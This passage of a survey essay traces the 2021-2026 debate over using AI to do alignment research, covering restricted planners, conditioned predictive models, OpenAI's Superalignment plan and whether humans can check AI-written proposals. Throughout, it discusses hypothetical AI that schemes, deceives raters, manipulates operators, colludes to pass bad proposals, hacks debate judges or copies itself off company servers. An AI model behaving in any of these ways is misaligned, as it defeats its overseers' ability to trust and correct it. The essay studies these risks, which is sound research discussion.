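This narrower claim is sound for plans that readers cannot follow. Yudkowsky pointed out that instructions for nanomachinery would run to megabytes, and nobody could check what they were all for. The claim is weaker for research that people can follow step by step. Shah argued that a written plan could cause extinction only if it were too complicated for the people executing it to see where it led. He thought AI had a real chance of being able to help with a pivotal act before it could write plans like that. An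 alignment paper also does little harm until somebody trains an AI according to its advice. But people ask for the paper in order to follow its advice, so they can't put off acting on it forever.

The argument is also incomplete without a reason to expect the planner to have a misaligned goal. Shah complained that when he asked for such a reason, he often heard only that a powerful system with a misaligned goal would kill people, which is circular. Yudkowsky gave him two reasons in February 2022. One is that training for an objective can produce a system with different objectives that only matched it during training, just as evolution produced humans who do not try to maximise how many descendants they have. The other is that human ratings contain systematic errors, so a system that learned exactly what earns high ratings would learn that deceiving the raters earns them too.

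These are good reasons to think a planner could end up with the wrong goals, but they do not show how likely that is, which is what Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Shah repeatedly said that he did not consider such systems safe, but that he saw no proof that they were almost certainly unsafe.

### Short plans and imaginary situations

Ngo also suggested limiting the planner to short, high-level descriptions of plans, so that it would have less room to manipulate whoever carried them out. Yudkowsky replied that he could already build a very safe planner of this kind, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He thought the danger came from how hard the system had to work to find its plan, however briefly it described the result.

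Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. For the AI to be safe, that share would have to be so small that it never finished the thought. He also doubted that an AI would separate its thinking into the parts people consider good and bad.

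His one-line program is a fair reply to Ngo's proposal as it stood, but a short output can still be useful. Some ideas are hard to find, yet short and easy to check once written down. If alignment research contains enough of them, a restricted system could be valuable and still leave its readers some protection. Neither man tried to estimate how many there might be.

Before he suggested short plans, Ngo had proposed changing the planner's task. It would be given a goal and a description of a situation, not necessarily its own, and would work out what would achieve the goal in that situation. Ngo thought such a system could reason about consequences without using that reasoning to pursue goals of its own, unlike an AI that chooses its words to achieve something in the real world.

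Yudkowsky conceded more to this idea than to the planner that only writes. He called it coherent and thought such a system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he doubted that training on imaginary problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about imaginary problems. He also noted that a text that could kill or corrupt its readers in an imaginary situation might do the same to its actual readers.

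His other objection was that anyone could give the planner a description of the real world. Without any internal change, it would then be the dangerous planner people had hoped to avoid. Soares noted that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was one, but said a single line of code could connect the planner's output to the world.

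This objection shows that the planner would be dangerous to own, especially if somebody stole it, but not that a careful owner would come to harm, since the owner could decline to add the line of code. But on Yudkowsky's timetable, less careful developers would have similar systems within two years, so one owner's restraint would help only until then. The design also suits some alignment questions better than others. A researcher could ask how to detect deception in an invented neural network with no human operators, but a question about a company's latest model and the staff who supervise it would reintroduce the real situation.

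### How hard a capable system has to try

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a search strong enough to do pivotal work will also find ways around people. Shah questioned this in 2022 in comments on the published transcript of his conversation with Yudkowsky. The discussion was about debate, a training scheme in which two copies of an AI argue for different answers and a human judge rewards the better one.

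Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that an AI debater that was really trying to win would think of hacking the judge or escaping from its computer, while one that was not trying would be too weak to do anything pivotal. He soon withdrew this as a false dichotomy, because an AI could try to win within the spirit of the rules. Shah thought the argument relied too heavily on the word "trying". In the strong sense of the word, he said, an AI trying to win a debate would take over the world to do so, but humans are very capable without trying in that sense.

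Bensinger replied that the strong and weak senses lie on a continuum. At one end, a person in an argument blurts out something angry. Further along, the person looks for a persuasive reply. At the far end, the person considers every possible means of winning. Shah agreed but saw no reason why useful work would require the far end.

A commenter objected that Shah could already search for persuasive replies, but this did not make him a better alignment researcher than every other human, so pivotal research must need a stronger search. Shah granted that one person's level of reasoning was not enough. But he found it plausible that AI would improve mainly by searching a similar range of options with better intuitions, rather than by searching an ever wider range. An AI might then become a far better researcher without considering a takeover.

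Humans are good evidence that a mind can do science without being willing to do anything for its sake, but they are weaker evidence about minds well above the human level, where Yudkowsky expected the danger. Shah claimed only that current knowledge did not rule out his account, and he thought it would reflect badly on humanity to have taken such a risk.

Byrnes thought straightforward debate training was more than 50% likely, and possibly more than 80% or 90% likely, to produce an AI with destructive motives. He argued that nothing in the training would make the AI averse to taking over the world. It would care no more about a takeover than people care about the exact spacing of pebbles on a pavement, until a takeover became useful for something it did want. Shah, who was defending the hopeful case, answered that a 50% chance of disaster in his story seemed plausible, and that his own estimate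 might be 30%, though it was very unstable.

### Predicting what researchers would write

By 2022, language models had made the hope more concrete. Because these models learn to predict text, someone might ask one for the paper that a good alignment researcher would write after years of further work. In his first session with Ngo, Yudkowsky had already rejected the idea of a pivotal act that consisted only of text prediction. He argued that a model must be able to reason deeply to predict text produced by deep reasoning, and that this ability makes it dangerous.

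Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, was more hopeful in a survey of several researchers' views on automating alignment research. Like Ngo, he took GPT-3 as evidence that an intelligent system need not behave like an agent. He thought that if developers could be sure a powerful model only predicted text, they should be able to get alignment research from it safely.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, worked out how this might be done. They treat a model's training data as the recordings of a camera pointed at the world. A prompt specifies text that the camera has recorded. The model infers what kind of world would most probably have produced that text, then predicts what the camera would record next. For example, users could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later. To answer well, the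 model has to work out what the researcher would have done in the meantime.

The prompt may imply things that its author never intended. Hubinger and his co-authors give the example of telling a model that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but one with information about his Bay Area childhood might infer that there has been an earthquake.

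John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought this could ruin the scheme. Suppose someone asks for an article that Paul Christiano will publish in 2040. A good predictor has to account for what the world will be like by then, and it may predict that a misaligned AI will probably have taken over and be writing articles in Christiano's name. The most accurate prediction would then be an article by that AI, and a model that produced it would be doing exactly what its makers trained it to do.

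Wentworth contrasted prediction with simulation. He thought it would be safe, in theory, to simulate alignment researchers in a stable environment and run the simulation very fast, similar to Arbital's example of the fifty uploads. The simulated researchers would keep working in a world where no AI had taken over. A language model instead predicts what is likely given the prompt, and its predictions can't simply exclude futures in which AI takes over.

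Hubinger and colleagues take the problem seriously, and compare a model that predicts a malign superintelligence to a person doing their best to imitate one. Their main remedy is to choose prompts that make a human author much more likely than an AI. But a prompt can supply only the kind of data that might have been recorded, such as a date, a web address or a statement that nobody has yet built AGI, and a misaligned AI could have forged any of these. Careful prompts can reduce the chance that the model predicts an AI author, but they cannot guarantee a human one.

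Asking for work from the near future helps, but it does not solve every problem. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that the internet already contains many stories in which an AI pretends to be friendly before turning on people. Developers may begin a prompt by introducing the model as a trustworthy assistant, but a deceptive AI would introduce itself in the same way. This worried Shah a little, but he thought it did not add much to the older fear, because an AI capable of a takeover could probably think of pretending to be friendly without reading about it.

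### Counting the bits

Wentworth used bits to measure how much optimisation an AI would have to do to turn a poor chance of solving alignment into a good one. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so if a fraction *p* of the possible outcomes are successes, picking out a success takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Raising a 50% chance to certainty takes one bit, while raising a one-in-a-million chance to certainty takes about 20, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. He considered the one-bit task much safer, because a system that optimises hard for something other than plain imitation goes wrong in subtle ways.

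The risk of getting a forged article depends on people's own chance of solving alignment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model gives a 1% chance to futures in which a misaligned AI publishes a fake solution. If it also gives people a 50% chance of finding a real one, about 98% of the futures with an announced solution contain a real one. If it gives people only a one-in-a-million chance, the fakes outnumber the real solutions by 10,000 to one. In both cases the user makes the same request and the model predicts correctly.

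This argument holds, and it implies that prediction becomes less trustworthy as people become less likely to solve the problem on their own, which is when they most need help. Wentworth concluded that people should do more alignment research themselves, to leave less for an AI to do. He thought their own research was safer because they can examine how they arrive at their ideas. The argument does not establish the actual number of bits. Wentworth said the field was too confused about alignment to know how close it was to a solution, so he gave one in a million as an illustration, not an estimate.

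One reply to Wentworth was that a model could imitate today's researchers instead of being asked for a paper from 2040. It could produce ideas very quickly, criticise them and pass the promising ones to humans. Thousands of imitation researchers working in parallel would be a huge help even if none of them was better than the originals. This avoids most of the problems with asking for a paper from a distant date, but the results depend more on how ideas are chosen. Picking the best-looking idea out of a thousand applies about ten bits of optimisation towards looking good, which is the same as being good only if the judge is reliable.

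Another commenter doubted that there was enough alignment research to imitate. Minerva, Google's model for solving mathematical problems, had learned from about five billion tokens of relevant text. All existing alignment research came to roughly 100 million tokens, and only a small part of it was clear and correct solutions. To produce good new ideas from so little text, a model would need to be much better at learning from few examples, which the commenter found worrying in itself.

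### Whether the model is really a predictor

Even a perfect prompt is useless if the model only behaves like a predictor while pursuing another objective. Hubinger thought the hard part was inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model has the objective its developers trained it for. He worried that training a model to predict better and better might eventually produce a system that plans to achieve its own goals.

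Yudkowsky had described to Shah how this could happen. He argued that a model can't predict what scientists write unless something inside it does the science. Someone without calculus who wants to predict the planets' orbits may need to invent it, which means setting goals and working towards them. Training might therefore find a small agent with unrelated aims that predicts well only while it expects someone to check, which would be a case of scheming. Yudkowsky asked what else training would find that could do the same work, though he did not claim it would find such an agent first.

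Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a language model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a deceptive agent seeking power, or something else. But they believe prediction is the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, because the objective is so simple. A pure predictor would make each output the best prediction it could. It would not steer a text towards something easier to predict later, let alone turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its accuracy.

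The simplicity of the objective gives some reason to hope that training will produce an honest predictor, but does not guarantee it. Tests of prediction cannot rule out a schemer, because one that expects checks would give the same answers. The proposal's safety therefore depends on the predictor being honest, which nobody could verify at the time, and on developers continuing to use something close to a pure predictor. Hubinger and his co-authors were unsure whether their account still applied to models given further training on human feedback, and companies now train their research systems as agents.

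### Other positions in 2022

Soares thought the choice between a predictor and an agent made little difference. According to the survey's summary of his view, which he did not review, solving alignment requires understanding how to control minds. An AI that solved the hard parts would have this understanding when people did not, and he thought the work required more advanced cognition than most engineering. He accepted that models like GPT-3 could help with brainstorming, summarising and writing, but did not think most of the difficulty lay in those tasks.

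Soares's argument is strongest against asking one AI for a complete solution. It is less persuasive against using AI for many smaller pieces of research, unless the essential insight cannot be divided up, which he assumed but did not show. Ethan Perez, another researcher in the survey, thought it unclear whether useful alignment work required a level of intelligence that brought misalignment with it. He noted that existing models could talk competently about deception without being deceptive themselves. This is evidence that a model can know about a danger without being disposed to cause it, although Soares was concerned with what far more capable systems would be able to do. Perez wanted researchers to build tools early so that they could plug in more powerful models as these arrived.

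Wentworth preferred to automate particular steps of research that people already understood well. His example was the thermometer, which automates an observation. It is much more useful than a device that imitates a person dipping a finger in water and reporting how hot it feels, because it relies on the discovery that a single number predicts which of two objects will warm the other. He was interested in programs such as AI Feynman, from the physicist Max Tegmark's laboratory, which looks for simple structure in data. Given readings from hundreds of sensors in a piston, a similar program might rediscover the ideal gas law. Such tools seem much easier to keep safe than a general automated researcher, but people have to find and understand each bottleneck before they can automate it, so the pace of research still depends on people.

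Ngo saw using AIs to align future AIs as more the default path than a plan, since the route to superintelligence would probably involve a lot of AI assistance whichever method people preferred. He was uncertain how dangerous the first AIs capable of superhuman alignment research would be, but tended to think they would seek power significantly less than humans do. In the meantime, he wanted people to continue ordinary alignment research so that AI would have something to build on. For instance, if they discovered some facts about how neural networks work inside, they could train an AI on those facts and use it to discover more.

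## 2022 to 2024: OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, and whether humans could check its work

In 2022 OpenAI made this idea part of its research strategy. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, proposed the alignment MVP as a more modest goal than fully solving the alignment problem.

### Leike's argument for a minimal system

His argument went roughly as follows:

1. People may be unable to find a complete solution unaided, so a plan should not depend on their finding one.
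2. An AI can help without being smarter than the best human experts, because it can work much faster and try many ideas in parallel.
3. Alignment research is short of people, so automation would let a company turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress.
4. Judging an idea is easier than having one, so people can let AI produce the research and spend their own time evaluating it.
5. If people can recognise good proposals, existing techniques such as training on human feedback may be enough to align a system that writes them.
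6. That system can help align a more capable one, which can do the same for the next.

The second premise requires much less than Yudkowsky thought necessary. It relies on speed and numbers, as Arbital's example of the fifty uploads does. The third describes Leike's own team, which wanted to pursue more projects than it had people for. This premise will not persuade anyone who thinks the field lacks a basic insight, since extra workers might then produce only more of the same kind of work.

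The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Leike asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. A very good idea among the million is useful only if someone can recognize it.

Conversely, Leike argued that if people cannot judge alignment proposals even with AI assistance, they cannot judge other people's proposals either. A researcher who solved alignment would then be unable to convince anyone, and every AGI developer would have to find its own solution. One commenter thought the opposite problem more likely, because informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily. Wentworth saw a difference between AI and human proposals, since people can examine how they arrived at their own ideas. Leike's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that doing the research by hand avoids the need for judgement, but it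 is not evidence that people's judgement is good enough.

He made his fullest case in December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, arguing that a research system should be much easier to align than an AI that acts in the world like a chief executive. It would need no internet connection, no lasting memory and no long-term goals, and its makers could deliberately damage its knowledge of subjects it didn't need. They could also accept slow and expensive safety methods, because the system would not have to compete with other companies' products. They would discard any work they could not rigorously evaluate.

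Ngo had suggested similar restrictions the year before, and Yudkowsky had asked what anyone would do with a mind weakened in this way. Leike's answer was to use it for ordinary research at a company like OpenAI, where he thought a much weaker system could clearly help. He expected to demonstrate this with fairly mundane AI. However, the restrictions do not apply to the system's findings. Leike noted that these findings would shape the next generation of AI, which would give a misaligned system a way to gain power. People would therefore have to examine the findings more closely than other work. He also conceded that a very similar system might speed up capability research more than alignment research.

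### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the company. Its goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years, by mid-2027, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to solve the rest of the problem. In the announcement, quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), OpenAI said that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

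Leike described the plan to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He expected AI to take over one type of task at a time, rather than replace employees one by one. He thought the whole industry would automate ordinary machine-learning work anyway, such as writing and running experiments, so his team would concentrate on the other tasks, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

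Jan Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people did only the remaining 1% and spent no time on the AI's share, they could get through up to 100 times as much research. If they did only 0.1%, the limit would be 1,000 times. But people also have to check the AI's work. If checking took them 4% as long as doing the work themselves, the limit of 100 would fall to about 20. The plan therefore requires checking to be reliable and to take much less time than the research itself.

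Filan put to Leike a version of Yudkowsky's objection that an AI able to do this work would already be dangerous. If OpenAI could align such a system, he asked, what problems would be left for it to solve? Leike replied that nobody knew whether AI would acquire the dangerous skills before the useful ones. He said developers could measure how well a model lies, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helps with research. The remaining problem would be to align a superintelligence, which would be far more general than the automated researcher, and people would want much stronger assurance that they had succeeded. He expected the first automated researcher to start by aligning the next version of itself rather than a superintelligence.

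Leike also denied that the system would need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results. Filan pointed out that choosing the next experiment requires understanding the big picture. Leike agreed, but said developers could describe the broader goal in the prompt. A person could judge straight away whether the direction looked good, so developers could reward the AI without waiting four years to see whether the project succeeded. This removes one source of danger, but it means the AI learns what good research is from people's impressions of it.

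The team lasted less than a year. Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over concerns about how much priority the company gave to safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team's end is evidence about how firmly a company will keep such a pledge, but not about whether the plan could work, since the team never had a human-level automated researcher to test.

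### Leike's position in 2026

Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and he still favours the plan. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that he was more optimistic than ever and that the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". By then Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code. It was also doing most of the work of reading records of AI behaviour, and it had passed the interview the alignment team uses to test people's research ideas.

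Leike did not think anyone had solved the alignment of superintelligence. Researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, which he called doing alignment "on easy mode". His team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which require judgement and may divide experts, and had made little progress. Alignment research is one of these tasks, but Leike thought the plan could still go ahead because researchers had found ways to score progress in several areas, for example by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving. A model that was poor at choosing projects could try a great many, and people could then filter the findings and have models repeat the most interesting experiments.

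Leike still relies on people being able to check the work. He expects them to understand what a human-level automated researcher is doing because alignment research is "our domain of expertise after all". A commenter replied that closely related models might make the same subtle errors throughout the research, with no independent group to catch them.

### The evidence that checking is easier

In 2022 Leike supported his fourth premise with examples from many fields. Football fans can tell which team is winning without being able to play. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could never build, and employers can assess staff in much less time than the staff spend working. He admitted that some products are exceptions. Few people can test a nutritional supplement, and many supplements on the market do not contain what is listed on the label.

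Leike's most relevant example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they made the same accept-or-reject decision on 77% of them. He considered this very high agreement for so little effort.

This agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submitted papers, and two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also does not show that the committees were right, since reviewers can agree because they share a misconception. Leike acknowledged doubts about whether NeurIPS papers advance knowledge, and claimed only that judging whether a paper will be accepted is easier than writing one that will be.

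He also gave counterexamples. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. An adversary can make checking even harder. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who does not know this will miss the flaw in the code. If reviewers suspect that code is malicious, they cannot safely run it, and it might be quicker to rewrite it.

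Leike proposed having AI help with the checking. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many subtle bugs in the code, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. In an OpenAI experiment he cited in 2022, people with a model's help found 50% more flaws than people working alone, even though the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for humans.

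OpenAI also tested whether models failed to point out flaws they could detect. It compared how well a model told good answers from bad ones with how well it explained what was wrong with the bad ones. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models got larger, which worried Leike. A model may also produce correct work that it cannot explain. Leike would discard such work, which protects reviewers from deception but loses some correct results.

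### Selecting for what impresses the reviewers

Wentworth raised the main objection soon after Leike proposed a minimal viable product for alignment. If people select the proposals that look most promising to them, or train an AI to write such proposals, they also select for proposals that fool them. He thought this meant that checking proposals would no longer be easier than generating them.

Christiano replied that this depended on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he said, people can recognise many results that they could never have produced. In other fields, where everything depends on complicated judgements, the gap between recognising good work and producing it is much smaller. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth answered that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because people have found precise definitions of the things they care about,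 and that alignment has no such definitions yet. Christiano thought that good definitions were also easier to recognise than to invent.

The commenter who worried about credulity gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers spent many years discovering the kinds of attack a cipher must resist, and the commenter guessed that designing AES after that took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. Christiano had no doubt that a good cipher is easier to recognise than to design. Both can be right, because an expert may judge a cipher quickly by relying on what earlier experts spent decades learning about how ciphers fail. Alignment researchers have no comparable record of how superhuman AI fails.

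Some invented numbers show how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose an AI writes 1,000,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and only 0.1% of the unsound ones. They will pass 9 sound proposals and about 1,000 unsound ones, so a proposal that passes has less than a 1% chance of being sound. In terms of odds:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of sound proposals accepted ÷ share of unsound proposals accepted)

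The odds that a proposal is sound are about 1 to 100,000 before review, and the reviewers improve them by a factor of 900, to about 1 to 111. This helps a great deal, because anyone looking for a sound proposal now has about 1,000 candidates to search instead of a million. But it would still be reckless to pick one of those candidates and use it to build a superintelligence.

Better reviewers change the result a great deal if they accept fewer unsound proposals:

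| Share of unsound proposals accepted | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass | Chance that a passing proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

Accepting every sound proposal, by contrast, would raise the 9 only to 10. Leike made the same point in his exchange with Wentworth. Reviewers can tolerate rejecting good work, because an AI can produce more, but they cannot tolerate accepting bad work. A strict panel that accepted one sound proposal in ten and one unsound proposal in ten million would pass about ten sound proposals for every unsound one, though it would often accept only one proposal in a million.

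How much a second round of review would help depends on whether the new panel makes the same mistakes as the first. If it had the original error rates and judged the 1,009 surviving proposals independently, it would pass about 8 sound proposals and 1 unsound one. However, a panel has already mistakenly accepted the unsound survivors. If the new reviewers have similar blind spots and accept half of them, about 500 unsound proposals would pass along with the 8 sound ones.

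It also helps to start with better proposals. If 1% of the million were sound, the original reviewers would pass 9,000 sound ones and 990 unsound ones. This favours an AI that imitates good researchers over one that generates ideas wildly. Training an AI to please the reviewers could get more unsound proposals through, since the AI may learn which mistakes they overlook. If the reviewers accepted 10% of the unsound proposals in the original million, about 100,000 would pass.

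Wentworth argued that convincing but wrong proposals must vastly outnumber convincing and correct ones, because correctness is an additional requirement that few convincing documents meet. Christiano pointed out that the argument applies equally to human authors, and that its conclusion stays the same however good the reviewers are, unless they are nearly perfect. He took this as a sign that the argument left out what mattered. In his view, an AI can fool people more easily than it can do good work if they only glance at the result, but good work soon becomes the easier way to convince them if they study it for a long time and well-informed critics look for flaws.

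Leike's position was closer to Wentworth's than his slogan suggests. He thought it unlikely that people without AI assistance could reject every bad proposal, although he did not rule it out for the first useful systems. He was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistance could supervise even superhuman alignment research. That depends on the quality of the AI critics, which could have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the proposals.

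### Programs that halt and software that is secure

Wentworth returned to the subject in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Computer scientists often think of checking as easy because of NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But NP leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample was that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

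Christiano disagreed, saying that if he asked for a program that stops and received one he could not understand, he would ask for a simpler one. An overseer who sets the task only needs to be able to judge enough of the possible answers to get the work done, not all of them. This is a good reply if simple answers exist, but nobody knows whether there is a method of aligning superintelligence that its overseers would find obviously correct.

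Wentworth thought the example mattered because a reviewer of secure software has to consider everything an attacker might do. He thought writing a secure program was easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. He also said that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If they were executed for missing an error, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either.

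Christiano's main reply was that flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm, so a second AI can search for them. As evidence, he cited a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious function. In the entries he had looked at, he found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out. Wentworth objected that if some flaws were too subtle to recognise even when pointed out, Christiano would not know he had seen one. Christiano said this can be settled in software, because people who claim to have found a weakness can prove it by attacking the program.

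Alignment researchers can run that test on existing models by training one and having another AI try to make it misbehave. They cannot safely do this with a superintelligence, so reviewers may have only an argument to judge when someone claims that a method will fail at that level. Another commenter noted that an AI critic can keep finding real problems without showing when none are left. If critics stop finding problems, either the proposal is sound or the critics aren't good enough.

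### The client who does not know what to ask for

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth turned from the AI's honesty to its users' ignorance. He compared them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink. The expert cannot convince the client that this is impossible. An honest and capable AI might likewise be unable to convince a company that the kind of alignment it asked for made no sense.

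Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. The model merely predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet, so its answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Colleagues inspect the model's internal workings, correctly find no deception, and wrongly conclude that they can trust the answer. Wentworth thought many people would spot this mistake, but he expected the real ones to be subtler.

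Repeated attempts will not fix an error of this kind, because people correct only what they notice. Leike's plan depends on researchers starting with a system that barely works, then repeatedly measuring and improving it. He admitted that measures such as human ratings would eventually mislead, but thought researchers could use each one for a while and then replace it with a better one. Wentworth's client would not know when to replace it.

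A later review of Wentworth's post defended outsourcing, arguing that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer thought that people who moved slowly, thought hard about each proposal and had strong protection against deception might get some value from an AI expert, but feared that a reckless company would consult its AI and carry out the reckless plans it suggested. Another critic said that Wentworth's argument proved too much, since people successfully pay others to think for them all the time.

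Wentworth does not believe this usually goes well. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to this one question. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, such as the refrigerator, he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers do not notice such faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He thought alignment research done by AI would have similar faults that people would not notice. One reader had the opposite experience with popular products, usually discovering clever features he had not known about.

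A mediocre refrigerator still keeps food cold, and people benefit from buying things they could not make. Wentworth needs a stricter standard for AI, and he gave one in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Most properties of a system may be easy to verify, but people cannot outsource its alignment if even one property is both hard to verify and necessary for human survival. This argument is stronger than the one about household goods, but it applies to the final decision to trust a powerful AI much more than to the research that leads up to it. A flawed tool for inspecting neural networks can still help people find problems they would otherwise miss.

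Wentworth thought there was almost no chance that Christiano was right about verification, but a significant chance that AI could do most alignment work successfully. He advised people hoping for this to become experts in aligning AI that is much smarter than humans, since each improvement in their understanding makes it a little safer to delegate the work to AI. Christiano's advice in 2022 had been fairly similar. He thought that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research by hand, and that doing a lot of it by hand was a good way to prepare to automate it.

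### Checking something smarter than the checker

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claimed that an AGI could produce no pivotal output that people could check and then safely use. He argued that a pivotal act people cannot already perform must draw on something the AI knows and they do not, so they cannot foresee all its effects. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. He added that people could not guarantee they would foresee everything even with a hostile human as clever as themselves. For example, he said people in the thirteenth century could examine a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air came out, because the design relies on physical laws unknown to them.

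The example works well against a plan that people have to carry out as it stands. But readers can learn the missing physics from a research paper and test each step before they rely on the next. Alignment research falls between the two. Readers can repeat an experiment on today's models, but they can only predict whether the method will work on a far more capable model that they have never observed.

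Christiano answered later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Contrary to Yudkowsky, he thought people could probably verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, because verifying is much easier than generating in almost every field of research and development. He also expected AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before they could double the pace of AI research. He rejected the assumption that one act had to be pivotal. He argued that aligned AI could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the dangers convincingly and by doing useful work that would otherwise be left for an unaligned AI to exploit.

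Christiano also responded to the suspicion that AI systems would conspire to approve one another's bad proposals. He replied that developers need not rely on the systems' goodwill, because they could train AI critics to compete at raising convincing objections, and training would select against critics that kept quiet. This works for objections that people can confirm, so it depends on the question in the disagreement with Wentworth, whether some flaws are too subtle to recognise. Christiano gave little argument for most of these points in the essay, and Yudkowsky had given little for the claim that checkable pivotal outputs do not exist.

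In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong argued that Yudkowsky had set the wrong standard, and that developers would be in about as good a position as they could hope for if AI made all previous alignment research obsolete. The commenter thought this would be far easier than building nanotechnology powerful enough for a pivotal act, because it would require only human-level AI, while the nanotechnology would require vastly superhuman AI. Human-level AI is also much easier for humans to check. The comparison is persuasive about how capable the AI would need to be, given how young the field is, but the field could make all its past work obsolete and still be far from solving the full alignment problem.

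Another commenter wanted to keep people in charge of the research and use narrower AI tools to make them more productive. The first commenter doubted that this would be enough. For the plan to work, AI would eventually have to make human researchers 10 to 100 times faster, not 1.5 to 4, and that would probably mean letting it work for long stretches with considerable autonomy.

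## 2023 to 2025: Could alignment research keep pace with capability research?

Making alignment researchers 10 to 100 times faster would help much less if AI sped up capability research by as much or more. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this problem as a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which do the same. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already run safely to get better at handling more capable ones, then use those in the same way.

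In Carlsmith's simple model, a developer is in danger of losing control once it has built an AI more capable than any it could use safely. AI labour can prevent this by raising the level of capability that is safe to use quickly enough, or by helping people hold capabilities back. For example, AI might forecast the dangers of the next model, or help rival developers negotiate a slowdown and check that everyone complies. Holding capabilities back also slows the safety loop, because safety researchers must keep working with the AI they already have.

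Wentworth objected that each developer has its own limits, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within them. Carlsmith had noted this complication but left it out to keep the model simple. But it means that a careless company could exceed its limits even if a careful one stayed within its own.

Carlsmith thinks the best time to use AI for safety work is a "sweet spot" in which AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers are willing to pause only briefly, he thinks there is a case for pausing then, when they would have capable AI to work with. He is not sure that the sweet spot exists, and Yudkowsky's objection to Ngo implies that it does not. Even if it does exist, AI might improve so fast that the period ends before anyone can do much. Carlsmith also admits that people are right to distrust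 a developer who races toward dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last moment.

Like Critch, he thinks a large improvement could come from many actions by many people and AI systems, rather than from a single pivotal act. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

### Why the work would have to be fast

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues for using AI labour roughly as follows:

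1. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work.
2. Once AI does most capability research, there may be very little time for that work.
3. Human researchers are scarce and slow.
4. If alignment research continues to depend on them, people will be safe only if the problem is easy or developers hold back for a long time.
5. Nobody can count on an easy problem, and long pauses will be hard to achieve.
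6. Alignment research therefore needs AI labour too.

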